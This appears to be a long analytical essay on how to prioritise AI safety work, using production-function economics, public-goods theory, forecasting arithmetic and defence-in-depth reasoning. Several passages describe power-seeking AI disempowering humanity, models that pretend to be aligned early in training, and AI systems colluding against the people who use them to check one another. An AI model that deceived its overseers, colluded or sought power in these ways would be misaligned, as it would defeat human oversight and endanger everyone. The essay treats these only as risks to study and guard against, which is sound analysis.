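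Kremer models a firm whose product takes n tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's value left after the worker does the task. A q of 0.95 might describe a worker who does the job perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%, or one who always leaves the product slightly flawed. Leaving out capital, expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. This product rule covers partial quality as well as outright success or failure. Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent and that quantity cannot make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

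When the qualities of individual tasks multiply, small differences in quality produce large differences in output. Ten tasks done at 0.95 quality preserve about 60% of the value, while ten at 0.90 preserve about 35%.

Kremer's main result comes from a positive cross-derivative, which means that improving one task increases the benefit of improving the others. The same is true in the worked example, where an extra point of coordination adds 0.18 of a point to the chance of success when alignment is at 0.3, and would add 0.30 if alignment rose to 0.5. Alignment researchers and people who work on treaties compete for the same money, but each group's success makes the other's work more valuable.

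In Kremer's model, the firms with the best workers in every other job will pay the most for a good worker in the last one, so the best end up working together. The firms' outputs are added because one firm's bad product doesn't destroy another's good one. With two workers at 0.9 and two at 0.5, two firms that each need two workers produce 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 if they sort by skill and 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 if they mix. But if a catastrophe at either of two AI developers would be a catastrophe for everyone, the developers form a single chain. The result is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.20, however the four people are divided between them, so the model gives no reason to send the best safety engineers to the most careful developer.

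Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, asked who will contribute to public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Kremer leaves that question aside. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of all contributions, but Hirshleifer described two other cases. Under a weakest-link rule, the amount is the smallest contribution, as when each household on an island maintains its own part of a sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest part. Under a best-shot rule, it is the largest, as when many laboratories look for a vaccine and the world needs only one that works. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers how far the public-goods framework suits advanced AI.

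Hirshleifer takes the minimum of contributions, while the nested case took the minimum of probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same, and so is the advice to work on whatever is lowest.

People tend to contribute too little to public goods because they hope others will provide them. Hirshleifer showed that this problem is much milder under the weakest-link rule, where an islander who neglects the wall knows that nobody else's stretch will make up for it. He also showed that it is worse under the best-shot rule, where a laboratory that expects a rival to find the vaccine can save its money. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the prediction with players who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

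Discovering an alignment method looks like a best-shot good if others can copy it. Developers will then be inclined to wait for each other's discoveries, which is a decent argument for charitable or public funding of alignment research. Using the method looks more like a weakest-link good, at least if one careless developer can endanger everyone. Barak would dispute that, since he thinks a majority of aligned systems could contain the rest.

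The more hopeful half of Hirshleifer's result applies less well to AI. His islanders are all flooded if the wall fails, and none of them profits from a low stretch in the meantime. An AI developer that skips a month of testing may gain customers long before anything goes wrong. The weakest-link rule also gives people a reason to match the lowest contribution they expect from others, because anything above it is wasted. The developers' staff described something close to this in July 2026, when they wrote that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Hirshleifer thought the rule explains why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. AI companies would be in that position only if there were a widely visible disaster or a widely believed forecast of one.

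Real cases may lie between the extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as the ends of a larger family that includes "weaker-link" goods, where low contributions count most but the others still matter. The product rule behaves this way. An economy can also follow different rules at different stages. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* models an economy in which a problem anywhere in the production chain reduces output, but finished goods can easily replace one another, so national income depends heavily on the most productive industries. The model can generate fifty-fold differences in income between countries. AI safety may have a similar mixture, in which several research programmes compete to supply the one alignment method that works, and that method is then one link in a longer chain.

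### Counting the worlds where alignment fails

The worked example assumes that coordination work has no value in the 70 out of 100 worlds where nobody solves alignment. *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* (Soto, 2024) drops that assumption. Soto built on unpublished work by Hjalmar Wijk and Tristan Cook to find out whether the next unit of effort might do the most good in cooperative AI, the field that tries to help AI systems work together and avoid destructive conflict.

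The model contains several powerful agents, which could be AGIs or states that rely on AI. Each either shares our values, roughly speaking, or doesn't, and each is either cooperative or not. The total value of the future is

U = b × U(good bargaining) + (1 − b) × U(bad bargaining)

where b is roughly the share of interactions that end in at least a minimally cooperative settlement. If good bargaining were worth 100, bad bargaining 20 and b were 0.5 (invented figures), the future would be worth 60, and raising b to 0.6 would add 8.

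People can influence only one of the agents, and they can spend effort in three ways. They can make it more likely to share our values, which is alignment work. They can also make it more cooperative if it does share them, or more cooperative if it doesn't. Soto differentiates U with respect to each kind of effort and compares the results.

Cooperation work can target AI systems that share our values or systems that don't. Suppose only a tenth of all agents share our values and we are equally likely to deal with any agent. Making agents with our values more cooperative then affects only a tenth of our dealings. But our own agent is a larger part of that small group, so changing it changes the group more. These two effects cancel, so the comparison depends only on how likely our agent is to turn out aligned or misaligned. Soto's advice is to "make cooperative the kind of system most likely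 to happen". If the probability of alignment is 0.3, as in the worked example, and both kinds of work take equal effort, cooperation work on misaligned systems would be worth 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as much as work on aligned ones.

This contradicts the product rule only because Soto's U can vary among worlds where the transition fails, while the product rule counts only safe transitions. Under that rule, a misaligned AGI that avoids a ruinous war is still a failure. A funder who cares only about humans surviving and keeping control should ignore work on making misaligned systems cooperative, unless it also helps humans bargain with such systems and survive.

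Soto acknowledges the limits of *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions*. Its estimates of b and of the two values of U seem to be its least grounded parts, and the cancellation fails if agents mostly deal with others like themselves. Soto also assumes constant returns, so that the thousandth hour of research adds as much as the first. That is a reasonable guess when nobody knows which hour will bring the breakthrough, but it fails for engineering that needs a minimum number of hours before it has any effect, where a small grant by itself may achieve nothing.

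In a follow-up post a day later, Soto adjusts the value of each kind of work for what our choices imply about civilisations elsewhere. If they reason as we do, our choice to work on cooperation is evidence that they have also chosen it and are neglecting the alternatives. The adjustment matters only to people who accept this reasoning and care about what happens in those civilisations.

One term in the model allows alignment work to do harm. If our agent is less cooperative than most agents that share our values, giving it those values lowers the group's average cooperativeness, which may make bargaining go worse. Soto also suggests that raising the share of agents with our values from 50% to 95% would probably make bargaining more stable, while raising it from 0% to 1% might make it less stable.

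### When more safety makes things worse

So far every gain from alignment work has been positive, apart from that one term. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, describe a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk will improve her grip and take her higher, but it won't stop her from falling eventually. A fall now may break a few bones, but a fall from higher up will kill her, so the kind thing to do is to refuse her the chalk.

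They argue that much AI safety work is like the chalk, and they need four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point. By failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things can be expected to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

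It follows that people should not provide the safety measures, unless those measures are likely enough to prevent failure altogether. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI without a safeguard would fail early and kill 10,000 people, while AI with the safeguard would kill 100,000 if it failed later. The safeguard then reduces expected deaths only if it has more than a 90% chance of preventing the failure altogether. If the later failure were a hundred times worse than the early one, the chance would have to exceed 99%.

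The argument doesn't apply to many precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous, and locking a door doesn't make burglars more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues also exempt some measures that soften the fall. Handles fixed to the rock face let the climber get higher, but she can also grab them on the way down. They concede too that, if there is a maximum to the damage, the argument applies only until the climb reaches a fatal height, so it has little bearing on an AI that could already kill everyone.

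The easiest premise to attack is that failure is certain, since safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Causing damage, they say, takes no such precision. They also argue that even if safety and danger were evenly matched, chance would eventually tip the balance, and the later it did, the worse the result would be. Barak's argument about attackers points the other way. If very large attacks are disproportionately difficult, a powerful system that goes wrong at random may not do as much harm as it could.

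Another response is that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This seems to miss the point, because a fall on the first climb may change how people behave on the second. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it falls far short of what they count as a failure, but it helped to change Amodei's mind about slowing down, and OpenAI's safety work grew faster afterwards. People can apparently learn from accidents much milder than the first failure in Cappelen and colleagues' argument. That is a reason to have safeguards that leave small accidents visible, rather than no safeguards.

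Looking only at the first failure can also mislead. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who will certainly destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000 unless someone intervenes, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times larger but is obviously still right, because 2,000 fewer people die. They accept this but doubt that AI works the same way, since an AI industry that looks safe might attract more money and reach the disaster sooner.

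The argument is strongest against alignment methods that work only up to some level of capability. Suppose, in the worked example, that such a method raises the chance of solving alignment from 0.3 to 0.4 but also makes developers and governments more confident, so they put less effort into coordination. If the chance of coordination falls from 0.5 to 0.375, the overall chance of success stays at 0.09. If it falls further, the alignment work has done net harm. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) advise governments and others acting in the public interest to support specifically the alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. They aim partly to help supporters of alignment work avoid adverse effects.

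Whether a partial alignment method reduces risk depends a good deal on what else is in place. If developers can agree not to build systems beyond the level where the method works, and outsiders can check that they comply, development stops at a level where a failure would be survivable. Without such a limit, the same research helps developers go past that level.

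## Allowing for conditions that succeed or fail together

People who multiply the probabilities of several conditions often don't adjust each probability for the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. If something such as competent government makes several conditions likely to hold together, the product is then too low, whether the estimate is of survival or catastrophe.

### Trump's six stages

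In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame. He thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of passing each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver said 2%. On the podcast where he gave that figure, one journalist said 0% and a colleague of Silver's said negative 10%, according to Gizmodo. After Trump had all but won, Silver wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

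Yudkowsky uses this forecast as his example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main complaint in *multiple stage fallacy* is that Silver probably did not condition each stage on the ones before. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied 25%. Silver certainly knew about conditional probability, but imagining that Trump has passed four stages changes people's minds much less than watching him do it.

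If we correct only that mistake, keeping 50% for each of the first four stages and using the markets' 75% for the remaining stages combined, the forecast rises to 4.7%. That is three times Silver's figure but still low. One election isn't enough to determine whether Trump was a long shot who got lucky or the early figures were also too low.

Yudkowsky also thinks people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. To get 75% from the last two stages, a forecaster needs something like 80% for one and 90% for the other, and anyone who has read about overconfidence will hesitate to say 90%. A person who never goes above 80% for any step can't give a ten-step outcome more than an 11% chance, however likely it is, so a sceptic can make the outcome seem less likely by adding steps.

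The remaining mistake is to treat a step as necessary when it can be bypassed. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight Silver had planned for in the sixth.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason in stages at all, and called it "a doomed methodology".

### Whether the method is at fault

That conclusion goes too far, because multiplying conditional probabilities is valid and only the numbers people multiply can be wrong. A commenter on *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* jokingly called the belief that the multiplication itself is an error the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy".

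People may also make the opposite mistake and fail to multiply when the events in a chain really are independent. Van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis could help explain why people allegedly do this. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all succeeding, but someone who doesn't multiply may still think the whole chain is likely to succeed.

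In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) defended the method because Yudkowsky had called one of Kaufman's estimates "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". The estimate was of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could be revived later. Kaufman replied that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones. For example, he thought a simulation of his mind was unlikely to be too expensive to run, because a society able to make one would probably have very cheap computers. He accepted that this kind of imagining is hard. In his first attempt, the vague "other reasons" for failure had added up to 75%.

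Kaufman added that businesses routinely predict in stages how many of the people who see an offer will buy, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can check each stage against thousands of customers, while nobody has a record of past AI transitions to check against.

An argument that lists many ways for something to happen can err in the other direction, by making it seem too likely. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a disaster and each has a 1% chance (invented figures, as before). The chance of at least one is 9.6%. A forecaster who is uncomfortable going below 5% for any route will give each one 5% and get 40%. In practice, hardly anyone does this calculation, and people instead call the case for disaster "disjunctive" and leave their listeners to imagine a large number.

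In the dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a character makes a similar complaint about arguments for doom. She asks for a version that doesn't suppose twenty-four independent things can go wrong, each with a 0.996 chance of going right, which gives about a 9% chance that something fails. The same reasoning would suggest that nobody could build a program that draws pictures from a written description, since so many separate problems have to be solved at once. Such programs exist because the problems are not independent.

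### Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power over humans will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Each probability in his estimate is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

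| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
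| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps, such as a developer releasing a dangerous system by accident. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, in a note that gave no new figures for the steps. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps would have been enough, since it raises the product to 12%.

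He had warned about most of Yudkowsky's objections himself, so what matters is how well he guarded against them. As a check, he also wrote a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. This is a weak check, since he had tried to keep the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. Low guesses for every step gave an answer of about 1%, and high guesses gave about 40%.

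Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave the same three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. He thought long lists of steps were part of the problem, because someone who gives every step 50% gets 12.5% with three steps and about 1.6% with six. That is a fair point, but it can't explain the gap between 5% and 77%, since both estimates used the short version and the difference came from disagreement about AI.

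Correlation seems most likely to matter between the trillion dollars of damage and the loss of control. Carlsmith expected "warning shots", smaller accidents that would alert people before a really large one. If the large one happens anyway, people have probably responded badly to the warnings, and the same people may respond badly to what comes next. Carlsmith agreed that things would look "dire" by then, but still gave the next step only a 40% chance. Soares doubted that there would be trillion-dollar warnings at all. A summary posted under his comments adds that he expected developers to carry on even if there were, much as governments have not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous despite COVID-19.

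Carlsmith named three things that might link his steps: Yudkowsky being right about AI in general, a fast takeoff concentrated in few hands, and "general civilizational incompetence". He doubted that all the steps are linked. How hard alignment is, for instance, seems to have little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives or how well society responds to it.

There is a little evidence about how people's answers are correlated. In 2023, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) answered Carlsmith's questions, and their combined figures were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.2%, but the group's figure for the whole argument was 1%. The gap could arise if some forecasters gave high answers at several steps, which the group's figures for single steps wouldn't show, though the way the organisers combined the answers may also explain it. Among the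 people who reviewed Carlsmith's report, those who thought alignment was hard also tended to think a takeover likely. But very few people took part, and the person who calculated this said that readers should put almost no trust in it. Correlated answers also don't show that the events are linked, because a pessimistic person can be pessimistic about unrelated things.

### Soares's estimate of survival

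Soares's list of fifteen things that must go right is open to the same objection as Silver's six stages, as Soares (writing as So8res) pointed out. He agrees that the items are correlated, mostly because "the world is derpy", meaning generally incompetent. Solving one problem is evidence that humanity can solve the others, so survival is likelier than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests. However many problems he adds, his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He also allows that some items could be bypassed. A good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination, and people might avoid the alignment problem by learning to copy human brains onto computers before they build AGI.

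The answer works, and it means that the length of his list matters much less than it seems to. His argument depends on how competent humanity is likely to be about AGI, and Soares says it would collapse if humanity quickly became much better at this than it appears to be at everything else. His evidence that it won't is mostly the American response to COVID-19, when the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. But Barak cited the pandemic as proof that governments can act fast. One pandemic is weak evidence, and people's competence may differ a lot from one subject to another.

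Soares recommends comparing step-by-step accounts of catastrophe and survival, because each tends to make its own conclusion look unlikely. In reply, Carlsmith warns against assuming that survival strictly requires every step in its account. Humanity has some chance of surviving even if AGI comes within twenty years, and a research community that isn't very competent might still solve alignment if the problem turns out to be fairly easy.

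### Two kinds of world

Suppose a safe transition needs three conditions that share a common cause, which is whether the world is competent. The world is competent with probability 0.3, in which case each condition has a 0.8 chance of holding. Otherwise, each has a 0.2 chance. The conditions are independent within each kind of world.

| World | Probability | All three hold | Contribution to success |
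|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.3 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.1536 |
| Not competent | 0.7 | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 0.0056 |

The chance of success is 0.159. Someone who didn't know about the two kinds of world would know only the average chance of each condition, which is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.38. Multiplying the three averages gives 0.055, about a third of the true figure.

Proper conditioning gives the right answer. The first condition has a 0.38 chance of holding. If it holds, the chance that the world is competent rises from 0.30 to 0.63, which gives the second condition a 0.58 chance. If that holds too, the chance that the world is competent rises to 0.87, which gives the third a 0.72 chance. The product of these three chances is 0.159. But few people who start by thinking that each condition will probably fail would raise the third to 0.72 just by imagining that the other two had held.

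Raising the chance that the world is competent by 0.05 makes success more likely by 0.05 × (0.512 − 0.008), or 0.025. Raising the chance of a single condition by 0.05 in both kinds of world adds only 0.011. The first gain is about 2.3 times the second, so broad work is the better purchase unless raising competence by a point costs more than 2.3 times as much as raising one condition by a point.

Most of this advantage comes from improving three conditions at once. Raising the chance of a competent world by 0.05 raises each condition's average by 0.03. Raising all three conditions by 0.03 in both kinds of world would instead produce a gain of 0.021. The remaining 0.004 arises because the improvements occur in the same worlds, which makes it more likely that all three conditions are met together.

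The gain from targeted work also depends on the common cause. Of the 0.011 gained from work on a single condition, 0.0096 comes from the competent worlds, because the other two conditions usually fail elsewhere. Funding only alignment research therefore helps mainly in worlds where people would also meet the other two conditions.

Conditions can also be negatively correlated, and then multiplying their average probabilities overstates the chance that all of them hold. Suppose that in half of all possible worlds developers race, which brings in money for alignment research but wrecks coordination, so alignment has a 0.8 chance of success and coordination 0.2. In the other half, the chances are reversed. Each condition has an average chance of 0.5, which suggests a 0.25 chance that both succeed, but the chance in each half, and so overall, is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

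### When a few worlds carry most of the risk

The competent worlds account for 96% of the chance of success in that example, although they are only 30% of the worlds. The risk of catastrophe can be just as concentrated. Parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers that go into a model, has a lopsided effect when the model multiplies them. If four steps have a 60% chance each and a fifth has 10%, the product is about 1.3%. No further step can raise it, because no probability is higher than 100%.

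An entrant to an essay contest on AI risk, with a background in health economics, asked 42 people for probabilities on steps much like Carlsmith's. For each of 5,000 simulated worlds, a computer picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers. Ignoring the differences between people's answers, the survey implied a risk of about 19%. When the simulation included those differences, the risk was below 3% in about half of the worlds and 50% or more in about one in twenty. The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, from a kind of average that gives little weight to rare high values.

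A funder who wants to lower the overall chance of catastrophe should plan around the ordinary average, which counts the rare high values in full, rather than the 1.6%. Suppose 90 worlds out of 100 have a 1% risk and the other 10 have a 60% risk. The average is 6.9%, and those ten worlds account for 87% of it. A project that halves the risk in the ten worlds lowers the average by 3 percentage points, while one that removes all the risk from the other ninety lowers it by only 0.9. Alignment methods that would work only if the problem turned out to be easy are like the second project.

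The essay recommends finding out which kind of world we live in. It suggests that the most useful question is whether people could stop an AI that already had substantial resources, because answers to that question differed most between the safe and the dangerous simulated worlds. That seems sensible, but the simulation takes each step's answer from a different person, which breaks any link between the steps. The average result of independent draws is the product of each step's average probability, so applying the method to the two kinds of world above would give 0.055 again. The method can show how widely the risk might vary, but it doesn't correct for a common cause.

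### Whether anyone can move a common cause

A common cause is the best argument for broad work, since improving it helps with every condition at once, including any that nobody has thought to list. But the argument works only if people can change the cause. Of Carlsmith's candidates, only civilisational competence clearly fits. Takeoff speed may depend mostly on facts about the technology. Yudkowsky being right about AI in general would link the steps as evidence rather than as a cause, because learning that he was right about one step should make us trust him about the next. In the worked example, the 0.3 could stand for any of these without changing the arithmetic. If it stood for the chance that Yudkowsky is wrong, a grant could help us find out whether he is, but it couldn't raise the figure.

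If broad work has made the world more competent, several conditions should improve, including some the work didn't target. For example, a programme that trains officials to use forecasts might be followed by quicker responses to security warnings and better enforcement of AI rules. To show that the programme caused these improvements, the people running it would have to say beforehand which changes they expected, and compare the agencies that took part with similar ones that didn't. Without the comparison, they could easily credit the programme with improvements caused by a change in public mood.

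After the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, safety work, coordination and independent evaluation all gained support, which is some evidence against Soares's view that warnings won't wake people up. But much of that support came from an accident that no funder had planned. Soares also argues that shaking the world tends to leave it in "some even stranger state". After the 2012 US election, he expected political pressure to produce a more enlightened left and a more libertarian right, but the 2016 election disappointed him.

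The changes a funder could hope for are also too small to observe directly. In the worked example, a targeted grant that adds one percentage point to a single condition raises the chance of success by 0.22 percentage points. A broad grant matches it by making a competent world 0.44 percentage points more likely. Nobody could measure either change, but alignment researchers can at least count the known faults they have fixed. Broad work probably has the best chance of producing similar evidence when it targets one body on which several conditions depend, such as the agency that would have to act on warnings about either a theft or a misaligned system.

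## Several routes to success and defence in depth

Most of the lists so far name things that must all go right. On a third view, there are several routes to a safe AI transition, and a big enough success on one could make up for failure on the others. If so, funders can back several routes and do more of whatever works, without having to find the bottleneck.

### A playbook instead of a plan

People who hold this view sometimes prefer the word "playbook" to "plan", because "plan" suggests that humanity fails by default and survives only if several unlikely things happen. A playbook is a set of moves, each of which improves the odds a little even if people neglect the others. A 2023 playbook for avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI has four parts.

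| Intervention | What a small success could do | What a big success could do |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Make early, roughly human-level systems safe if the problem turns out to be fairly easy | Supply a cheap method that works far beyond human ability, so that aligned systems greatly outnumber misaligned ones |
| Standards and monitoring | Make careless development embarrassing for companies, even if the rules are voluntary and leaky | Lead governments to adopt the rules and enforce them worldwide |
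| A careful, successful AI company | Pay for safety research and set practices that rivals copy | Gain a lead of several months and spend it on having AI do alignment research |
| Information security | Make stealing a powerful model slow and unreliable, even for a state | Perhaps contain misaligned AI, though this is a long shot |

The playbook's author thinks humanity has a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. If so, small gains are valuable, because in some scenarios a little more work would prevent a takeover. Someone who agrees with Soares that survival needs fifteen things to go right would expect a small gain on one of them to achieve almost nothing.

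The claim that one big success could be enough covers only three of the four interventions, since the playbook offers little for security beyond the long shot. The careful company is the riskiest of the three, because its leaders will always have a reason to move fast now and be careful later, and outsiders cannot be sure they will keep their word. The author, who disclosed a family tie to Anthropic, still thinks helping such a company can be worthwhile.

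In the playbook, success also requires two stages: developers first have to build very powerful AI that is safe, and then somebody has to keep other people from deploying dangerous systems. Suppose each stage has three independent ways to succeed, each with a 0.4 chance (invented figures). The chance that at least one works is 0.784 for each stage, so the chance of getting through both is about 0.61. If any one of the six were enough for the whole transition, the chance would be about 0.95. Having several routes helps a lot in either case, but success in one stage can't make up for failure in the other.

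### Plans that branch

Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, criticises "depth-first" plans, in which every step relies on the earlier ones. His example is the safety plan that Google published in April 2025, which he considered the best from any frontier developer. He lists eight conditions that it depends on:

1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
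2. When stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to work out how to make them safe.
3. Somebody can tell what level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests bring out dangerous abilities if a model has them.
5. Google can align the AI that it uses for alignment research, or can spot misalignment easily, or doesn't need that AI to be aligned.
6. Google spends enough computing power on this research, although other uses would be more profitable.
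7. An AI good enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat.
8. An AI that is strong but not superintelligent can solve alignment in principle.

If each condition had a 0.9 chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the plan would have a 0.43 chance of working. Dickens wrote most of the post soon after Google's plan came out but published it a year later, so he isn't sure it describes the companies' current plans.

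One of the first two conditions can hold without the other. In Filan's interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Albanie, who helped write Google's plan, explained that it assumes AI improves smoothly as computing power and research effort grow, but not necessarily over calendar time. If AI does more and more of the research, effort could grow so quickly that people have no time to respond, even though no single step is a jump.

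Dickens would like more conditions like the fifth, which any of three things would satisfy. Google's plan also has two lines of defence. Developers try to train a model not to pursue bad goals, and they use what researchers call AI control to limit the harm it could do if that training fails. In Dickens's ideal plan, developers take one action that depends on condition A, another that works without A but depends on B, and a third that works without either but depends on C.

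Suppose A, B and C are independent and each has a 0.6 chance of holding. The chance that at least one action works is then 0.936. If all three actions also require the company to spend enough on safety, and the chance of that is 0.7, the plan's chance of success falls to 0.655. Raising the chance of A by 0.1 now adds only 0.011, while raising the chance that the company spends enough by 0.1 adds 0.094, more than eight times as much. The shared requirement now limits the plan most, and adding more actions that depend on it won't change that.

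A commenter on Dickens's post suggested adding safety measures that need few resources and don't interfere with anything else. One example was publishing stories in which AI systems behave well, so that future models learn from them. The commenter expected little from this alone, but thought many such measures together might be worthwhile.

Dickens gives MIRI's comparison of four scenarios, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, as the broadest plan that anyone has published. "Off Switch and Halt" is the policy that MIRI favours. In the "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and to control it worldwide. "Light-Touch" is close to today's world, with private companies and limited regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to damage them. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of each:

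| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of people who already favoured a halt. Even so, the four scenarios are not separate chances of success, because the world can be in only one of them at a time. MIRI thinks three of the four carry an unacceptable risk. By planning for all four, governments could prepare for whichever one they end up in and try to move to a better one.

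Two of the scenarios also depend on many things going right. In the US National Project, the government must keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its lead into lasting dominance and prevent a power grab at home. In Threat of Sabotage, companies need security good enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough that rival governments can watch and damage the project. A funder who paid for near-perfect security would therefore close this route.

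Dickens thinks Off Switch and Halt depends on the fewest conditions. But Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks and say the research needed to end a halt safely might take decades.

### The arithmetic of layers

Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Safety engineers often picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. An accident happens when the holes line up.

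Suppose three layers of defence each fail 30% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail in 2.7% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they fail for exactly the same reasons, all three fail in 30% of cases, and two of the layers add no protection.

Most real layers of defence are neither fully independent nor certain to fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance of something that defeats all three layers at once, such as a manager switching them all off to save money. If each layer still fails 30% of the time overall, it must fail about 22% of the time when the manager leaves it on. All three then fail in about 11% of cases, four times as often as independent layers would. A fourth layer of the same kind would lower this only to 10.2%, but halving the chance that the manager switches them off would lower it to 6%.

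Overlap between failures also affects which layer to add. If the existing layer fails 30% of the time, a candidate that fails only 25% of the time, but always in cases where the existing layer also fails, leaves both failing in 25% of cases. A candidate that fails half the time, but independently, leaves both failing in 15% of cases. The second candidate is the better addition, although it is much less reliable on its own.

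Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, apply this picture to humanity as a whole. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which can happen in four ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban the research that would make it so powerful.
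- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it.

Cappelen and his co-authors define each of these stories as enough on its own to avoid destruction. Multiplying the chances that each story fails therefore gives an estimate of the chance of destruction. If those chances were 0.9 for the barriers, 0.9 for a ban, 0.5 for the goals and 0.6 for detection, the estimate would be about 0.24.

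Each figure has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. A world that could not agree on a ban despite the danger is probably also worse than average at finding and shutting down dangerous systems. If that raises the last figure from 0.6 to 0.8, the chance of destruction rises to 0.32. One reply to the taxonomy points out that layers can also wear away gradually, as when a financial system loses its resilience without anybody noticing. They might then all be weak at the same time without any single event having caused it.

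A funder can support work on three of the stories but can't create the scientific barrier that the other one requires. Recent progress in mathematics and AI research also makes an early barrier look less likely. All four stories concern the destruction of humanity by AI, so humanity surviving under a permanent dictator would count as a success.

### How alignment techniques overlap

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) asks whether alignment techniques fail in the same circumstances. The answer matters because developers such as Google and OpenAI have said they rely on defence in depth, which combines several imperfect techniques in the hope of making a system safe. In the paper's extreme example, ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time are much better than one that fails 1% of the time, because all ten fail together only once in ten billion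 cases. But if the ten always fail together, they fail 10% of the time and the single technique is better.

They consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- **High alignment tax.** The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system. If it is high, developers may not pay it.
- **Capability jumps.** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves suddenly.
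- **Early deception.** A model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- **Collusion.** AI systems cooperate against the people who use some of them to check the others.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- **Difficult checking.** Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
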